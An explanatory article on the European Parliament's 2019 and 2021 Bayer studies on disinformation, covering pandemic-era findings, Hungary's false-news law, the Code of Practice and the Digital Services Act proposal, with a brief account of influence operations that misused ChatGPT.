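# The 2021 update of the European Parliament's study on disinformation, by Judit Bayer and co-authors

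## The 2019 study and its 2021 update

Two studies for the European Parliament, dated February 2019 and April 2021, share the title *Disinformation and propaganda*. Both cover how organised online deception affects democracy and the rule of law in the European Union, and what lawmakers should do about it. The rule of law means, roughly, that a government acts within the law and that independent courts can make it do so. Judit Bayer, a media lawyer from Budapest, was lead author of both studies. The second updates the first and covers January 2019 to January 2021, including the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

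### Who asked for the studies and who wrote them

The European Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) requested the study *Disinformation and propaganda*. The Parliament's policy department for citizens' rights, an in-house service that supplies committees with research, commissioned it from outside experts. It appeared on 28 February 2019, three months before the European elections.

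*Disinformation and propaganda* (Bayer, Bitiukova and colleagues, 2019) had six authors. Bayer was scientific coordinator and editor. Her co-authors were Natalija Bitiukova, an independent consultant; Petra Bárd and Judit Szakács of the Central European University; Alberto Alemanno of the business school HEC Paris; and Erik Uszkiewicz of the Hungarian Europe Society. Three researchers linked to the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, also contributed, and CEPS reissued the 202-page text as its own report. The study is based mainly on existing material. It assesses research from communication studies, political science, internet policy, law and behavioural studies, and reviews international and national laws and the industry's attempts to regulate itself.

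Bayer, Szakács and Uszkiewicz wrote the update with four new co-authors, Bernd Holznagel, Katarzyna Lubianiec, Adela Pintea and Josephine B. Schmitt. In *Disinformation and propaganda*, Bayer, Holznagel and colleagues (2021) surveyed two years of disinformation campaigns, government responses inside and outside the EU, the work of civil society, and psychological research on how people succumb to manipulation or resist it. The 2019 title referred to the functioning of the rule of law, and the update added "and democratic processes".

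Which committee asked for the update is less certain. The Parliament's online entry for the 2019 study names LIBE, but its entry for the update names no committee. The publisher also changed, from the citizens' rights department to the Directorate-General for External Policies. The most likely candidate is the special committee on foreign interference in democratic processes, known as INGE, which the Parliament set up in June 2020. The European Parliament's *Draft agenda* (2021) for INGE's meeting of 13 April, the month the update came out, lists Bayer's presentation of the update as the first substantive item. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Proces-verbal* (2021), list eight members who spoke on that item. This is good evidence but only circumstantial, because a committee can hear a study that it did not order.

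Studies of this kind advise the Parliament, but they do not represent its position, and their recommendations are not binding. The Parliament takes a position when its members vote, as when the full chamber adopted INGE's own final report by a large majority on 9 March 2022 (IEU Monitoring, 2022). A newspaper or campaign group that cites either of the Bayer studies as something "the European Parliament found" is attributing the views of six or seven outside experts to the Parliament.

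### Disinformation, misinformation and manipulative propaganda

Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive, or to gain money or power, and that can cause public harm. Misinformation is false content that people spread without meaning to deceive. Manipulative propaganda is political persuasion that works by deception or psychological pressure, which it can do even when every statement in it is true.

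If a party's campaign staff forge a government letter about the closure of a town's hospital and post it a week before an election, they are spreading disinformation. A nurse who believes the letter and forwards it to her colleagues is spreading misinformation, because she does not intend to deceive anyone. Now suppose the staff instead collect accurate reports of patients who died in the hospital, pay to show a new one to the town's elderly residents each morning, and use two hundred fake accounts to post outraged comments underneath. This is manipulative propaganda. It works by frightening residents and making them think that many of their neighbours are angry. A fact-checker could refute the forged letter but not the adverts, because the reports in them are accurate.

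For the 2019 study, Bayer, Bitiukova and colleagues (2019) drew up a definition that treats disinformation and propaganda together. Content has to meet four conditions:

- it is wholly or partly false, manipulated or misleading, or it relies on unethical techniques of persuasion;
- it concerns a matter of public interest;
- its makers intend to create insecurity, hostility or polarisation, or try to disrupt democratic processes;
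- automated or aggressive techniques spread or amplify it.

Bayer and her co-authors give examples of such techniques: social bots (software that runs accounts posing as people), artificial intelligence, micro-targeting (messages for narrow groups selected by their personal data) and paid human "trolls".

The condition about unethical persuasion includes the hospital adverts, even though they are true. The condition about intent excludes the nurse. It also seems to exclude a website owner who invents political stories purely for advertising income, although the European Commission's 2018 definition of disinformation expressly counted economic gain as a motive. The condition about technique is the most restrictive of the four. It does not clearly cover a lie that a politician tells once, from a personal account, to people who chose to follow it.

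The definition applies whether the source of a campaign is a government or a private group, foreign or domestic. Much of the EU's early work on disinformation, such as the task force that its diplomatic service created in 2015, dealt with Russia. Bayer and her co-authors needed a broader definition because the danger they ultimately warn about comes from a country's own rulers.

### From online manipulation to weaker courts

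Bayer and colleagues start by analysing how new technology changed the workings and structure of the democratic public sphere, where citizens learn about common affairs and argue over them. When newspapers and broadcasters carried most political news, editors decided what to publish and were legally responsible for it. The whole audience received the same item, so opponents could see it and reply. On social media platforms, anyone can publish, and software called a recommender system chooses and ranks different content for each user. A campaign can tell pensioners one thing and students the opposite without either group noticing. Bots and paid trolls can make a marginal opinion look common, and popular posts tend to spread further.

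An election gives a government authority because citizens have formed a judgement and expressed it. If a campaign has deceived them about the facts or about what their neighbours think, or has used their personal data to find out what frightens them, their votes are still counted correctly but don't express a free judgement. Bayer and colleagues describe this as damage to two groups of fundamental rights. The first covers data protection, privacy, human dignity and autonomy, and the second covers freedom of expression and the right to seek and receive information.

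The study is about online deception, but it has the rule of law in its title because a party that wins office by manipulation gains the ordinary powers of a parliamentary majority. It can change how the country appoints judges, hand the public broadcaster to its supporters, steer state advertising towards friendly newspapers and cut back the rights of its critics. Each of these makes the next election easier to win and harder to challenge. This was already a concern in February 2019. The Commission had opened the EU's procedure for serious threats to its founding values against Poland in December 2017, and the Parliament had done the same against Hungary in September 2018, in both cases partly over the independence of the courts.

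This rests on the view that democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights each fail without the others. Voters cannot choose freely without the rights to speak and to be informed. Those rights offer little protection unless courts can enforce them against the government. It is hard for courts to stay independent for long when voters can no longer remove the government. Manipulation of public debate can therefore harm courts and newsrooms that were never directly targeted.

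It is easy to document that platforms changed the distribution of political messages and that a determined majority can weaken courts. The middle link in the chain, that manipulation decided an election, is harder to show. Someone would have to separate the effect of manipulation from those of wages, immigration, a tired incumbent and everything else that affects votes, and a study based on existing research and law cannot do that by itself. The Polish and Hungarian cases do not provide the missing evidence, because both governments came to power for many reasons and their later treatment of the courts does not show how they won.

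Part of the argument still holds without this link, because the damage to rights does not depend on the result of the vote. A campaign that harvests people's data and uses it to deceive them violates their privacy and interferes with their judgement even if the party behind it loses badly. This harm is enough to justify rules on data and advertising, but it does not support the larger claim that disinformation brings down the rule of law, which requires the manipulators to win because of the manipulation.

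### What the 2019 study recommended

Bayer and colleagues regard disinformation and propaganda as symptoms of deeper structural problems in societies and their media. They therefore argue that policy should identify and address the vulnerabilities that false stories exploit, rather than target the content. For example, a forged letter about a hospital is most effective in a town where hospitals have closed without warning before and nobody trusts the local paper to check the story. Deleting the letter changes neither condition. Addressing the vulnerabilities also avoids a legal difficulty, since most false statements about politics are lawful. An authority with the power to remove such statements would also help the kind of government that the study warns about.

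The recommendations fall under two headings. One is democratic resilience, which covers immediate steps for the European elections of May 2019, regulation of political and issue advertising, data protection, civic education, a greater role for science in policymaking, and further research. Issue advertising promotes a cause, such as lower immigration, without necessarily naming a party or candidate, so a law that covers only party advertising would not apply to it. Data protection is included because micro-targeting relies on personal data.

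The other heading is media policy, which covers trust in the media and the obligations of platform providers. In early 2019, the large platforms' measures specifically against disinformation rested mostly on the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which several of them had signed voluntarily in 2018. Since 2000, EU law had shielded companies that store users' posts from liability for illegal content they did not know about, and it did little about content that was harmful but legal. If policy is to leave individual posts alone, platforms' duties have to concern how the service operates, such as who paid for an advert, whether an account is automated and how the ranking works. Later EU legislation also distinguished between content and system.

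Bayer and colleagues want these measures at EU level because the problem crosses borders. This is persuasive for platforms and advertising, since one company serves all the member states and a campaign in one country can buy its adverts from another. The argument is weaker for civic education, where the EU may support national governments but not replace them. The study's own argument implies that a government that owes its position to manipulation has little reason to teach schoolchildren how to recognise it, even though its country most needs the lessons. Education and trust in the media also take years to build, and the elections that gave the study its urgency were twelve weeks away.

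### What the 2019 study left out

Bayer and colleagues deliberately limited the scope of the 2019 study. They left out conspiracy theories, unpaid trolling and diffuse misinformation, meaning falsehoods that circulate without anyone organising them. They also left out hate speech and propaganda that circulates offline.

The narrow scope was defensible for a study of threats to elections. An organised campaign has a budget, a client and usually a supplier, and the law can regulate each of them. The nurse who forwards a forged letter has none of these, and any rule that covered her would restrict the speech of an ordinary citizen who is merely wrong. Narrowing the scope also kept the evidence manageable, since nobody can survey every false belief in circulation.

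By the spring of 2020, the material omitted in 2019 had become central. People across Europe were sharing claims about miracle cures and the theory that 5G phone masts spread the coronavirus, and many of them believed what they shared and earned nothing from it. Much of this material would fall outside the 2019 definition because it involved neither hostile intent nor bots or paid amplifiers. Disclosure rules for political adverts would not have covered it either. The definition also does not easily cover a danger that Bayer and colleagues single out in the update, disinformation from politicians in high office, whose audiences already trust them and who can reach millions without buying fake accounts.

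## What the 2021 update found about disinformation in the pandemic years

In February 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that an "infodemic" had accompanied the new coronavirus. Jacob, Hausemer and colleagues (2023) explain in *The effect of communication and disinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a later study for the European Parliament, that the WHO meant so much information about a problem that people struggle to find a solution. An infodemic includes sound advice, rumours and honest mistakes as well as disinformation. The number of English-language fact-checks about the virus rose by more than 900% between January and March 2020, according to *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation*, a Reuters Institute factsheet that four Oxford researchers wrote that spring.

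Bayer, Holznagel and colleagues (2021) concluded that the impact of disinformation between January 2019 and January 2021 differed considerably from that of earlier years. Disinformation increasingly merged with genuine content, and its sources became even harder to identify. Its impact was particularly strong when people with high political authority spread it, because citizens trust and pay attention to them. This is quite different from the 2019 picture of organised campaigns that rely on bots, paid trolls and micro-targeting.

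### False stories made from true material

True information can lead to false beliefs. International data sharing sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines, and that speed then fed rumours and vaccine hesitancy, as Van Raemdonck and Meyer point out in a paper on disinformation as a hybrid threat. Anyone who posted that scientists had produced a vaccine in under a year was correct, but readers could wrongly conclude that nobody had tested it properly.

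The Oxford researchers measured how common such mixtures were by classifying 225 English-language claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading in the first three months of 2020. In 59% of them, somebody had twisted or reworked existing and often true information, while 38% were complete fabrications. One post showed vegan food left on an otherwise empty supermarket shelf and joked that not even panic buyers wanted it. The photograph was real, but it came from Texas in 2017, before Hurricane Harvey. Another post passed on advice from somebody's uncle, who recommended washing your hands but also claimed that a temperature of 27°C kills the virus. The sample contained no deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings made with artificial intelligence.

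These figures support the finding that false and genuine content mixed, but they cover a single quarter and cannot show that the mixing increased. The researchers also report that reworked claims drew 87% of the likes, comments and shares in the sample, and they call the difference in engagement statistically significant. Their test result (t = 1.241 with 137 degrees of freedom) does not support this, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The data are therefore better evidence that reworked claims were common than that they spread further than invented ones.

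Half-truths are also harder to correct. Of the false COVID-19 stories studied in *Covid-19 disinformation*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, fact-checks worked least well against the one closest to the facts. Some stories contain nothing a fact-checker can check. *Disinformation 2.0* (Garcia-Camargo and Bradshaw, 2021) describes two formats that were successful during the 2020 US presidential election. In the first, a post opens with a phrase such as "a friend just told me" and asks readers to copy the text into their own posts. Each copy then looks like a first-hand account from somebody the reader knows, although the original friend may be six or seven steps away. In the second, an influential commentator "just asks questions" about vaccines or ballots, which puts the burden of proof on officials even though the commentator has claimed nothing.

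The 2019 definition covers most of this because it includes partly false content and unethical persuasion. The finding also supports the 2019 advice to leave individual posts alone and address the distrust that makes them believable. It counts against any policy that relies mainly on labelling false statements.

### Sources that are harder to identify

Bots and fake accounts leave traces that investigators can follow, such as hundreds of profiles created on the same day that post the same sentence. Platforms wrote their rules on "inauthentic behaviour" to address such networks. In the 2020 US election, however, Garcia-Camargo and Bradshaw found that real users coordinated the most prominent false narratives, including the #StopTheSteal groups' claim that Democrats had stolen the election. Platforms were much slower to act against real people than against fake accounts.

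Political Capital (2022), a research institute in Budapest, mapped the "grey zone" of Hungarian media, which consists of outlets that conceal who writes, edits or owns them. Its researchers followed the hyperlinks in campaign messages from the five months before the April 2022 election. Government and opposition parties both appeared to use such outlets, but anonymous pro-government ones dominated the network.

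In October 2026, OpenAI exposed an operation that hid its source but published genuine research. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operatives set up the Social Research Center, which posed as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They appeared to control it through an invented person. The local staff they recruited apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and produced much of the centre's published work as original research in good faith. Meanwhile, the operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that two months earlier OpenAI had banned another group of pro-Russian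 accounts, which had promoted an Israel-based think tank that falsely attributed work to real researchers.

Readers of the centre's website could not have discovered any of this by checking its articles, which were largely sound. OpenAI had the advantage of seeing what the operators typed into ChatGPT. The 2019 definition would not cover the staff, because they had no hostile intention and their research needed no bots, but their work made the operation look respectable.

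### Falsehoods from people in power

Journalists report what a head of government says, supporters repeat it, and in 2020 the platforms' own rules gave prominent speakers extra protection. Facebook introduced an exception for "newsworthy" posts in 2016, and other platforms treated politicians' speech similarly. Before the 2020 election, Twitter several times marked posts by President Donald Trump as violations of its election rules but left them up, citing the public interest. Garcia-Camargo and Bradshaw note that the newsworthiness argument is circular, because a famous person's fame is what makes their statements newsworthy. They found that the accounts that repeatedly spread the most pervasive false stories were overwhelmingly verified accounts of partisan media, influencers and political figures.

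For the Reuters Institute factsheet, researchers recorded whether each false claim came from a politician, celebrity or other prominent figure, or from an ordinary member of the public, and added up the likes, comments and shares. Prominent people accounted for 20% of the claims and 69% of the engagement.

The second figure rests on a smaller sample than the first because the researchers found engagement data for only 145 of the 225 claims. Prominent people were responsible for 15% of those, or about 22 claims. On these numbers, an average claim from a prominent person attracted roughly twelve times as much engagement as one from anybody else. With so few claims, a handful of very popular posts could account for most of the difference. One of the prominent people was an American technology entrepreneur, so the 69% measures fame rather than political authority.

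The engagement figures omit data that could shift the result in either direction. They leave out television audiences, although more than a third of the claims from prominent people included statements in public or to the media. They also leave out private groups and messaging apps, where ordinary users probably spread many false claims. A comment counts as engagement even if the commenter is ridiculing the post.

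The factsheet therefore supports the claim that prominent people attracted far more attention per falsehood, at least in English during the first months of the pandemic. Bayer and colleagues go further, claiming that the impact was greater because citizens trust those in authority. Showing that would require evidence of what people believed or did afterwards.

The 2019 study traced how a deceptive campaign could lead to weaker courts. If the 2021 update is right, the process can also start with a government already in office. Such a government can use the attention that comes with power to mislead citizens and stay in office, however it first got there.

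### How people resist manipulation

Bayer and colleagues report that research into the psychology of manipulation and resilience was producing more detailed results, and that civil society's work had flourished, particularly in building resilience to disinformation. One method psychologists were developing in those years, inoculation, aims to build emotional and intellectual resistance to manipulative techniques, as AICGS's *Inoculating Against the Other Virus* explains. The method is modelled on vaccination. A teacher or a short video first warns people that somebody may try to manipulate them, then shows them a weakened example of the trick and explains how it works. They should then be able to recognise the trick in new messages. The Cambridge psychologists Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2021) brought this approach to NATO's centre for strategic communications in *Inoculation Theory and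 Misinformation*, six months after the update appeared.

Inoculation works better than fact-checking against content that mixes truth and falsehood, because it teaches people about the technique and does not depend on any single statement being false. Someone who has learned how an old photograph can illustrate a new event may pause at the photograph of the supermarket shelf without knowing that the shelf was in Texas. The method seems weaker against a trusted leader, because people would have to suspect a speaker they have already decided to believe.

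People also have to apply what they learned while using a feed that makes this harder. A 2026 discussion paper from the German research institute WIK describes how software that ranks posts by engagement favours emotional and polarising material. It often makes negative campaigning more visible too, which gives politicians a reason to campaign more aggressively. The paper also highlights the "news finds me" attitude of people who wait for news to reach them instead of looking for it, so that the ranking software determines more of the news they see.

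### Governments as source and regulator

In response to the infodemic, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania, Spain and Sweden criminalised the spread of false information or planned to, according to Jacob and colleagues. They found that Hungary was the only EU country to pass a law aimed at disinformation about COVID-19.

The Hungarian parliament, where Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally held two thirds of the seats, adopted the measure on 30 March 2020. During a state of emergency, anyone who publicly spreads a falsehood or a distorted fact that could obstruct efforts to protect the population risks one to five years in prison. The ban on distorted facts addresses the mixing of true and false content that the update describes, but police and prosecutors must decide when somebody has distorted a correct figure. In May 2020 police took a man in Gyula from his home over a Facebook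 post about hospital beds cleared for COVID-19 patients, and released him without charge. The Constitutional Court upheld the offence in June but limited it to people who must have known that their statement was false or who had distorted the facts themselves.

Bleyer-Simon (2023) calls the government behind this law "one of the major sources of disinformation" in Hungary. He writes that after 2010, Fidesz and its business allies restructured the public sphere through new media laws and the capture of public and private media. According to Political Capital's *Final Report* on the 2022 election, authorities under the ruling party's informal control had no intention of acting against false stories in the campaign. Political Capital's director, Péter Krekó, reviewed Bleyer-Simon's text, so the two assessments are not entirely independent. By these accounts, the state could prosecute a citizen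 for an inaccurate post about hospitals while its authorities ignored campaign falsehoods that helped the ruling party.

Hungary is an extreme case of a conflict of interest that every government faced. In the Oxford sample, the largest category of false claims (39%) concerned how public authorities were handling the virus. A government that punishes such claims is judging statements about its own conduct, and citizens who distrust it have little reason to accept its judgment. Another European Parliament study, *The Impact of Disinformation on Democratic Processes and Human Rights* (2021), similarly concluded that measures against disinformation can themselves harm rights and democracy. According to CMPF's *Policies to tackle disinformation in EU member states during elections* (2023), the Media Pluralism Monitor, a regular survey of European countries, also checks whether national rules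 against disinformation respect freedom of expression.

### Foreign operations and domestic leaders

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, has treated foreign disinformation as "Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference" and has expanded its capacity to detect it since 2015. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Robert Schuman Foundation, a French think tank, wrote that Kremlin propaganda was the main threat of this kind identified in Europe. Solid evidence supports the concern. Jacob and colleagues place Russia and China at the forefront of COVID-19 disinformation operations. *A Few Observations About State-Centric Online Propaganda* (Ruohonen, 2021) analysed pro-Kremlin material from 2015 to early 2021 and found that Germany, Poland and the EU itself were the main targets within Europe outside Russia and Ukraine.

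Ruohonen's data come from East StratCom, the diplomatic service's task force on Russia. The data can show that Russian campaigns are large and persistent, but not that these campaigns matter more than domestic ones, because nobody gathered the domestic ones for comparison. Any official count by a body whose mandate is to track foreign campaigns has the same problem.

Researchers who studied both foreign and domestic disinformation gave more weight to domestic actors. In the United States, Garcia-Camargo and Bradshaw contrast Russia's interference in the 2016 election with the 2020 election, when the new threats came from domestic users. In Europe, Political Capital's *There is no easy way out of the disinformation threat* (2021) identifies Moscow as the long-standing source but adds that some EU governments had begun to spread manipulative anti-EU narratives centrally.

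More recent cases make foreign and domestic disinformation harder to separate. In its lessons from the European elections of 2024 and 2025, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) reports that foreign operations increasingly involve domestic politicians and influencers who amplify their messages. The operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 also relied on other people's credibility. OpenAI found that campaigns placing false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those using fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators also told their superiors that one story had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament, though they had a reason to exaggerate their success.

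This supports the update's emphasis on speakers whom the public already knows and trusts. The foreign threat is still important, because a foreign service can reach the public through a domestic politician, who may not know who started the story. No study cited here measures how much of the disinformation in the EU comes from foreign sources and how much from domestic ones. The update's emphasis on domestic leaders is therefore better supported as a claim about how many people they reach than about who produces most of the disinformation.

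### Whether disinformation changes votes

Some researchers doubt that disinformation has the effects that politicians attribute to it. *Debunking assumptions about disinformation* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, warns that all the attention to the subject makes it easy to assume we already know everything about it. The best evidence for doubting that disinformation changes votes comes from the United States. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users with data on the posts they could have seen from Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 campaign. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of it was among strong Republicans. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Users saw far more posts from domestic news media and politicians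 than from the Russian accounts.

The 2026 operations fit this pattern in part. Iranian operators used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which received few likes, views or replies. They did better with seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names, and one of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. Antoniuk reports that some of the Russian fakes spread widely enough for governments to deny them. A denial shows that officials noticed a story, but neither a denial nor a large audience shows that anyone changed their vote. OpenAI was struck by how closely both campaigns resembled operations from before AI, with AI only making some of the work easier.

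People who consider disinformation a serious danger can point to harm beyond elections. Jacob and colleagues conclude that false claims about COVID-19 affected public opinion, undermined compliance with emergency measures and may have helped the virus spread. The last effect is the most serious, but it is also the least certain, because people who already distrusted the authorities were probably more likely both to believe such claims and to ignore the rules.

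The update emphasises false statements by political leaders, whereas Eady and colleagues studied posts from obscure foreign accounts. Such posts may change few minds, but a president's false statement may still have a large effect on people who already support him. It can persuade them to act without changing how they vote, and a study that looked only for changed votes would miss that effect. After Trump lost the 2020 election, a crowd that believed his claims of fraud stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, in the last month that the update covers.

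## The EU proposals of December 2020 and the update's advice on platforms

On 7 January 2021, the day after the attack on the Capitol, Facebook blocked Trump's account indefinitely. Twitter banned him permanently a day later. Both companies acted under their own rules. Chancellor Angela Merkel's spokesman called the permanent ban problematic and said that legislators should set the limits of free speech, rather than the managers of social media companies. The more common complaint in Europe was that platforms did too little. Both complaints were arguments for legislation, which the European Commission had proposed about three weeks earlier.

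### Why the Code of Practice was losing support

Since October 2018 the EU had relied mainly on the Code of Practice on Disinformation. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were the first technology companies to sign it, along with advertising trade associations. The signatories promised to cut off advertising income to sites that spread disinformation, label political and issue adverts, act against fake accounts and bots, help users find reliable sources, and support researchers. Each company chose which commitments applied to its business and reported on its own progress, and the Code provided for no fines.

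The Commission reviewed the Code in 2020, using the companies' self-assessments, a monitoring report from national broadcasting regulators, a consultancy's study and its own report on the 2019 European elections. It called the Code a first-of-its-kind achievement that had made platforms more open about their policies. But it found that the companies applied the Code unevenly across platforms and countries and lacked shared definitions, and that the commitments had gaps. For instance, if a company reported removing two million fake accounts, a regulator could not tell whether that was most of them or a tenth.

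In *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021), the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending and programmes, assessed the EU's 2018 action plan against disinformation. The Code was the part of that plan that dealt with platforms. The auditors found that the plan had been relevant but incomplete when the EU drew it up, and that its implementation was broadly on track but had not delivered all the intended results. They focused on the strategic communications division of the EU's diplomatic service and made recommendations on coordination and accountability, so their findings are better evidence about the EU's own arrangements than about the platforms' conduct. The report came out in June 2021, too late for Bayer and her co-authors to use.

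*Self-regulation 2.0* argues that because binding EU human rights law protects free elections and prohibits discrimination, it is "highly questionable" to leave the protection of these rights to private platforms without permanent regulatory oversight. This argument would hold even if every signatory of the Code had kept all its promises, because a company that protects a right voluntarily could stop doing so.

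Voluntary rules do have one advantage, because most disinformation is lawful and a company can decline to promote it more easily than a parliament can forbid it. The Commission therefore kept the Code and proposed to add legal supervision.

### The European Democracy Action Plan

The Commission published the three-part European Democracy Action Plan on 3 December 2020. As a policy programme, it announced laws, funding and guidance but imposed no duties itself.

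In the part on elections, the Commission promised a law on the transparency of paid political content, which it intended to propose in 2021, and said it would consider restricting micro-targeting and psychological profiling in politics. The DSA would oblige platforms to disclose who paid for an advert. The new law was meant to also cover the parties, consultancies and data brokers involved in a campaign.

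The Action Plan's part on media freedom covered the safety of journalists, abusive lawsuits that aim to silence critics through legal costs, and the ownership of news outlets. It also called on governments to distribute state advertising fairly and openly. In 2019, Bayer and her co-authors had worried about governments that reward friendly newspapers and capture broadcasters. The Action Plan was weakest on this problem because it relied largely on recommendations and monitoring, which a government that has captured its country's media can ignore.

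In the part on disinformation, the Commission promised to issue guidance in spring 2021 on how the signatories should strengthen the Code, and to set up a permanent system for monitoring it. It also distinguished between misinformation, disinformation, influence operations and foreign interference, because each needs a different response. A person who shares a rumour in good faith may need better information, while sanctions may be the right response to a foreign intelligence service that runs a network of fake accounts.

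*Regulating Big Tech to Counter Online Disinformation* describes the Action Plan and the DSA proposal together as a turning point in a policy the Commission had been developing since April 2018. That description fits the DSA better than the Action Plan, which mostly extended earlier work. The DSA would let regulators fine a company for the way it ran its service.

### The Digital Services Act as first proposed

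The Commission's Digital Services Act proposal of 15 December 2020 kept the existing rule that a company which stores users' posts is not liable for illegal content it does not know about. It also added duties that increased with the size of the service. The heaviest duties applied to very large online platforms, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

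Every year, such a platform would have to assess three kinds of systemic risk arising from its service:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to certain fundamental rights, namely privacy, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination and the rights of children;
- intentional manipulation of the service, for example through fake accounts or bots, with foreseeable harm to public health, minors, civic debate, elections or public security.

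The platform would then have to reduce these risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means. If it discovered that a few hundred automated accounts could push any story into its list of trending topics, it might change how it compiled the list. The change would affect true and false stories alike, so nobody would have to judge whether a particular story was true. The Commission had a practical reason to give the platform this task, since only the platform can see how its systems work, but the platform also has a commercial reason to find that the risks are small.

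Two other duties would make the assessment harder to falsify. Each year, an independent auditor paid by the platform would check whether the platform had met its obligations. If the auditor was not satisfied, the platform would have a month to respond. Regulators could order a platform to give data to approved university researchers studying systemic risks, who might find that a false story had reached far more people than the platform's assessment implied. However, the platform could ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets, and the proposal gave journalists and campaign groups no comparable access.

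Platforms would have to explain the main criteria their recommender systems used and offer at least one option that did not rely on profiling the user. Someone who chose a simple list of the newest posts, for example, would no longer be shown posts selected because software predicted they would make that person angry. This would help only people who changed the setting, since everyone else would keep the company's preferred ranking.

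Very large platforms would have to keep a public, searchable record of each advert until a year after they last showed it. The record would include the advert, who was behind it, when it ran, how many people it reached and whether the advertiser had aimed it at particular groups. A journalist could find any conflicting promises that a party had made to different groups and publish them side by side. The measure depends on somebody doing this before the election.

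The Commission would also encourage platforms to join codes of conduct. Joining would be voluntary, but auditors would check whether companies kept their commitments, and regulators could consider an unexplained refusal to join when deciding whether a company had broken the law. The Commission meant these measures to give the Code of Practice legal backing. Fines could reach 6% of annual turnover, which for Facebook in 2020 would have been about $5 billion.

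EU legislation did not define disinformation, as KInIT's *Dissemination of disinformation and the behaviour of online platforms* notes, although definitions in non-binding texts were largely consistent. The DSA proposal did not need a definition because its duties concerned risks and systems. Without one, however, a platform, an auditor and a regulator could disagree about whether a particular campaign counted as a risk.

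### How the proposal would have treated a prime minister's false claim

Suppose the prime minister of an EU country writes on a very large platform that vitamin D protects healthy adults from COVID-19 better than any vaccine. The account is genuine and has three million followers, and nobody has paid to promote the post.

The claim is lawful in this prime minister's country but could be illegal in another member state, because the proposal defined illegal content by reference to both EU and national law. *The perils of legally defining disinformation* examines a "plethora" of national laws on false news and false information.

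Because the post is legal, the rules on illegal content have no effect. Doctors can report the post, but their reports do not make the platform liable, because liability depends on knowing about illegal content. National authorities cannot use the DSA to order the post's removal. The platform also has no duty to suspend the prime minister for repeating the claim, since that duty covers only users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

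The platform's own terms may still prohibit false health claims. The proposal would require the company to publish such restrictions and to enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' rights. CER's *Will the Digital Services Act save Europe from disinformation?* (2022) explains that, for most of the negotiations, lawmakers agreed to let platforms decide how to handle material that was "lawful but awful". Platforms could remove it, label it, show fact-checked information beside it or leave it alone. A company that exempts politicians because their words are newsworthy could keep doing so if its terms included that exemption.

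If the platform removed the post, the proposal would require it to give the prime minister its reasons, and she could complain to the company and then take the dispute to an independent body. The doctors would have no equivalent right to challenge a decision to leave the post up. The platform would not have to give reasons if it only labelled the post or showed it to fewer people, so the prime minister might never learn that it had reduced her audience.

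The annual risk assessment is the duty most likely to matter, but it fits the post poorly. Harm to public health appeared only under the third kind of risk, which concerned intentional manipulation of the service. A prime minister who writes to her own followers under her own name is using the service as intended. If her staff ran two hundred fake accounts to make the post look popular, that would clearly count as manipulation. Without the fake accounts, a regulator would have to argue that she manipulated the service merely by lying on it, or that her post harmed her followers' freedom to receive information. Both arguments are possible, but a company facing a large fine would contest them.

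The advertising rules would apply only if her party paid to promote the post. Followers who chose a feed without profiling would probably still see it, because they follow her. Researchers could later request data on how far it spread, which might influence the next year's assessment but would come too late for anyone who had already refused a vaccine. The proposal also let the Commission initiate crisis protocols for emergencies such as pandemics, under which platforms would prominently display information from EU or national authorities. In this country, the national authorities are part of the prime minister's own government.

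So a platform could meet every one of these duties and leave the post online. The Commission chose this deliberately, explaining that platforms should not be obliged to remove harmful but lawful content because of the consequences for freedom of expression. The final law kept the same approach. Enarsson, in *Countering ‘Lawful but Awful’ Disinformation Online*, describes how the EU avoids censoring content by emphasising assessing and reducing systemic risk. Hungary's law on pandemic falsehoods had already shown that there is a good case for this restraint.

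Still, the example shows that the proposal did not match Bayer and colleagues' emphasis on leaders in high office. It dealt best with fake accounts and hidden advertisers, which had been the main concern in 2019, and worst with a well-known person lying in public.

### What the update set out to recommend

The proposals, including the DSA, were still drafts less than two months old when the update's research period ended in January 2021. The Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet amended them, and no regulator had applied them.

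The update's abstract describes its advice only in general terms. Bayer and her co-authors aimed to recommend legislative and policy measures that would protect democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights from disinformation. They also wanted "to create a structured informational ecosystem which promotes and protects these values". The abstract lists no specific measures for platforms, governments, the media or civil society. It also doesn't assess the DSA proposal or the Action Plan, so it shouldn't be cited as support for the DSA or criticism of it.

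The abstract also does not define a structured informational ecosystem. The word "ecosystem" suggests that platforms, news outlets, public authorities and audiences affect one another, so a rule for only one of them will not be enough. "Structured" suggests that somebody should arrange the parts deliberately. The prime minister's followers see her post in a feed that software orders largely by what keeps them reading. In a more structured system, the feed would still show her post, but it might also have to show the national medicines agency's advice on vitamin D, or a report from a newspaper with professional editors, next to it.

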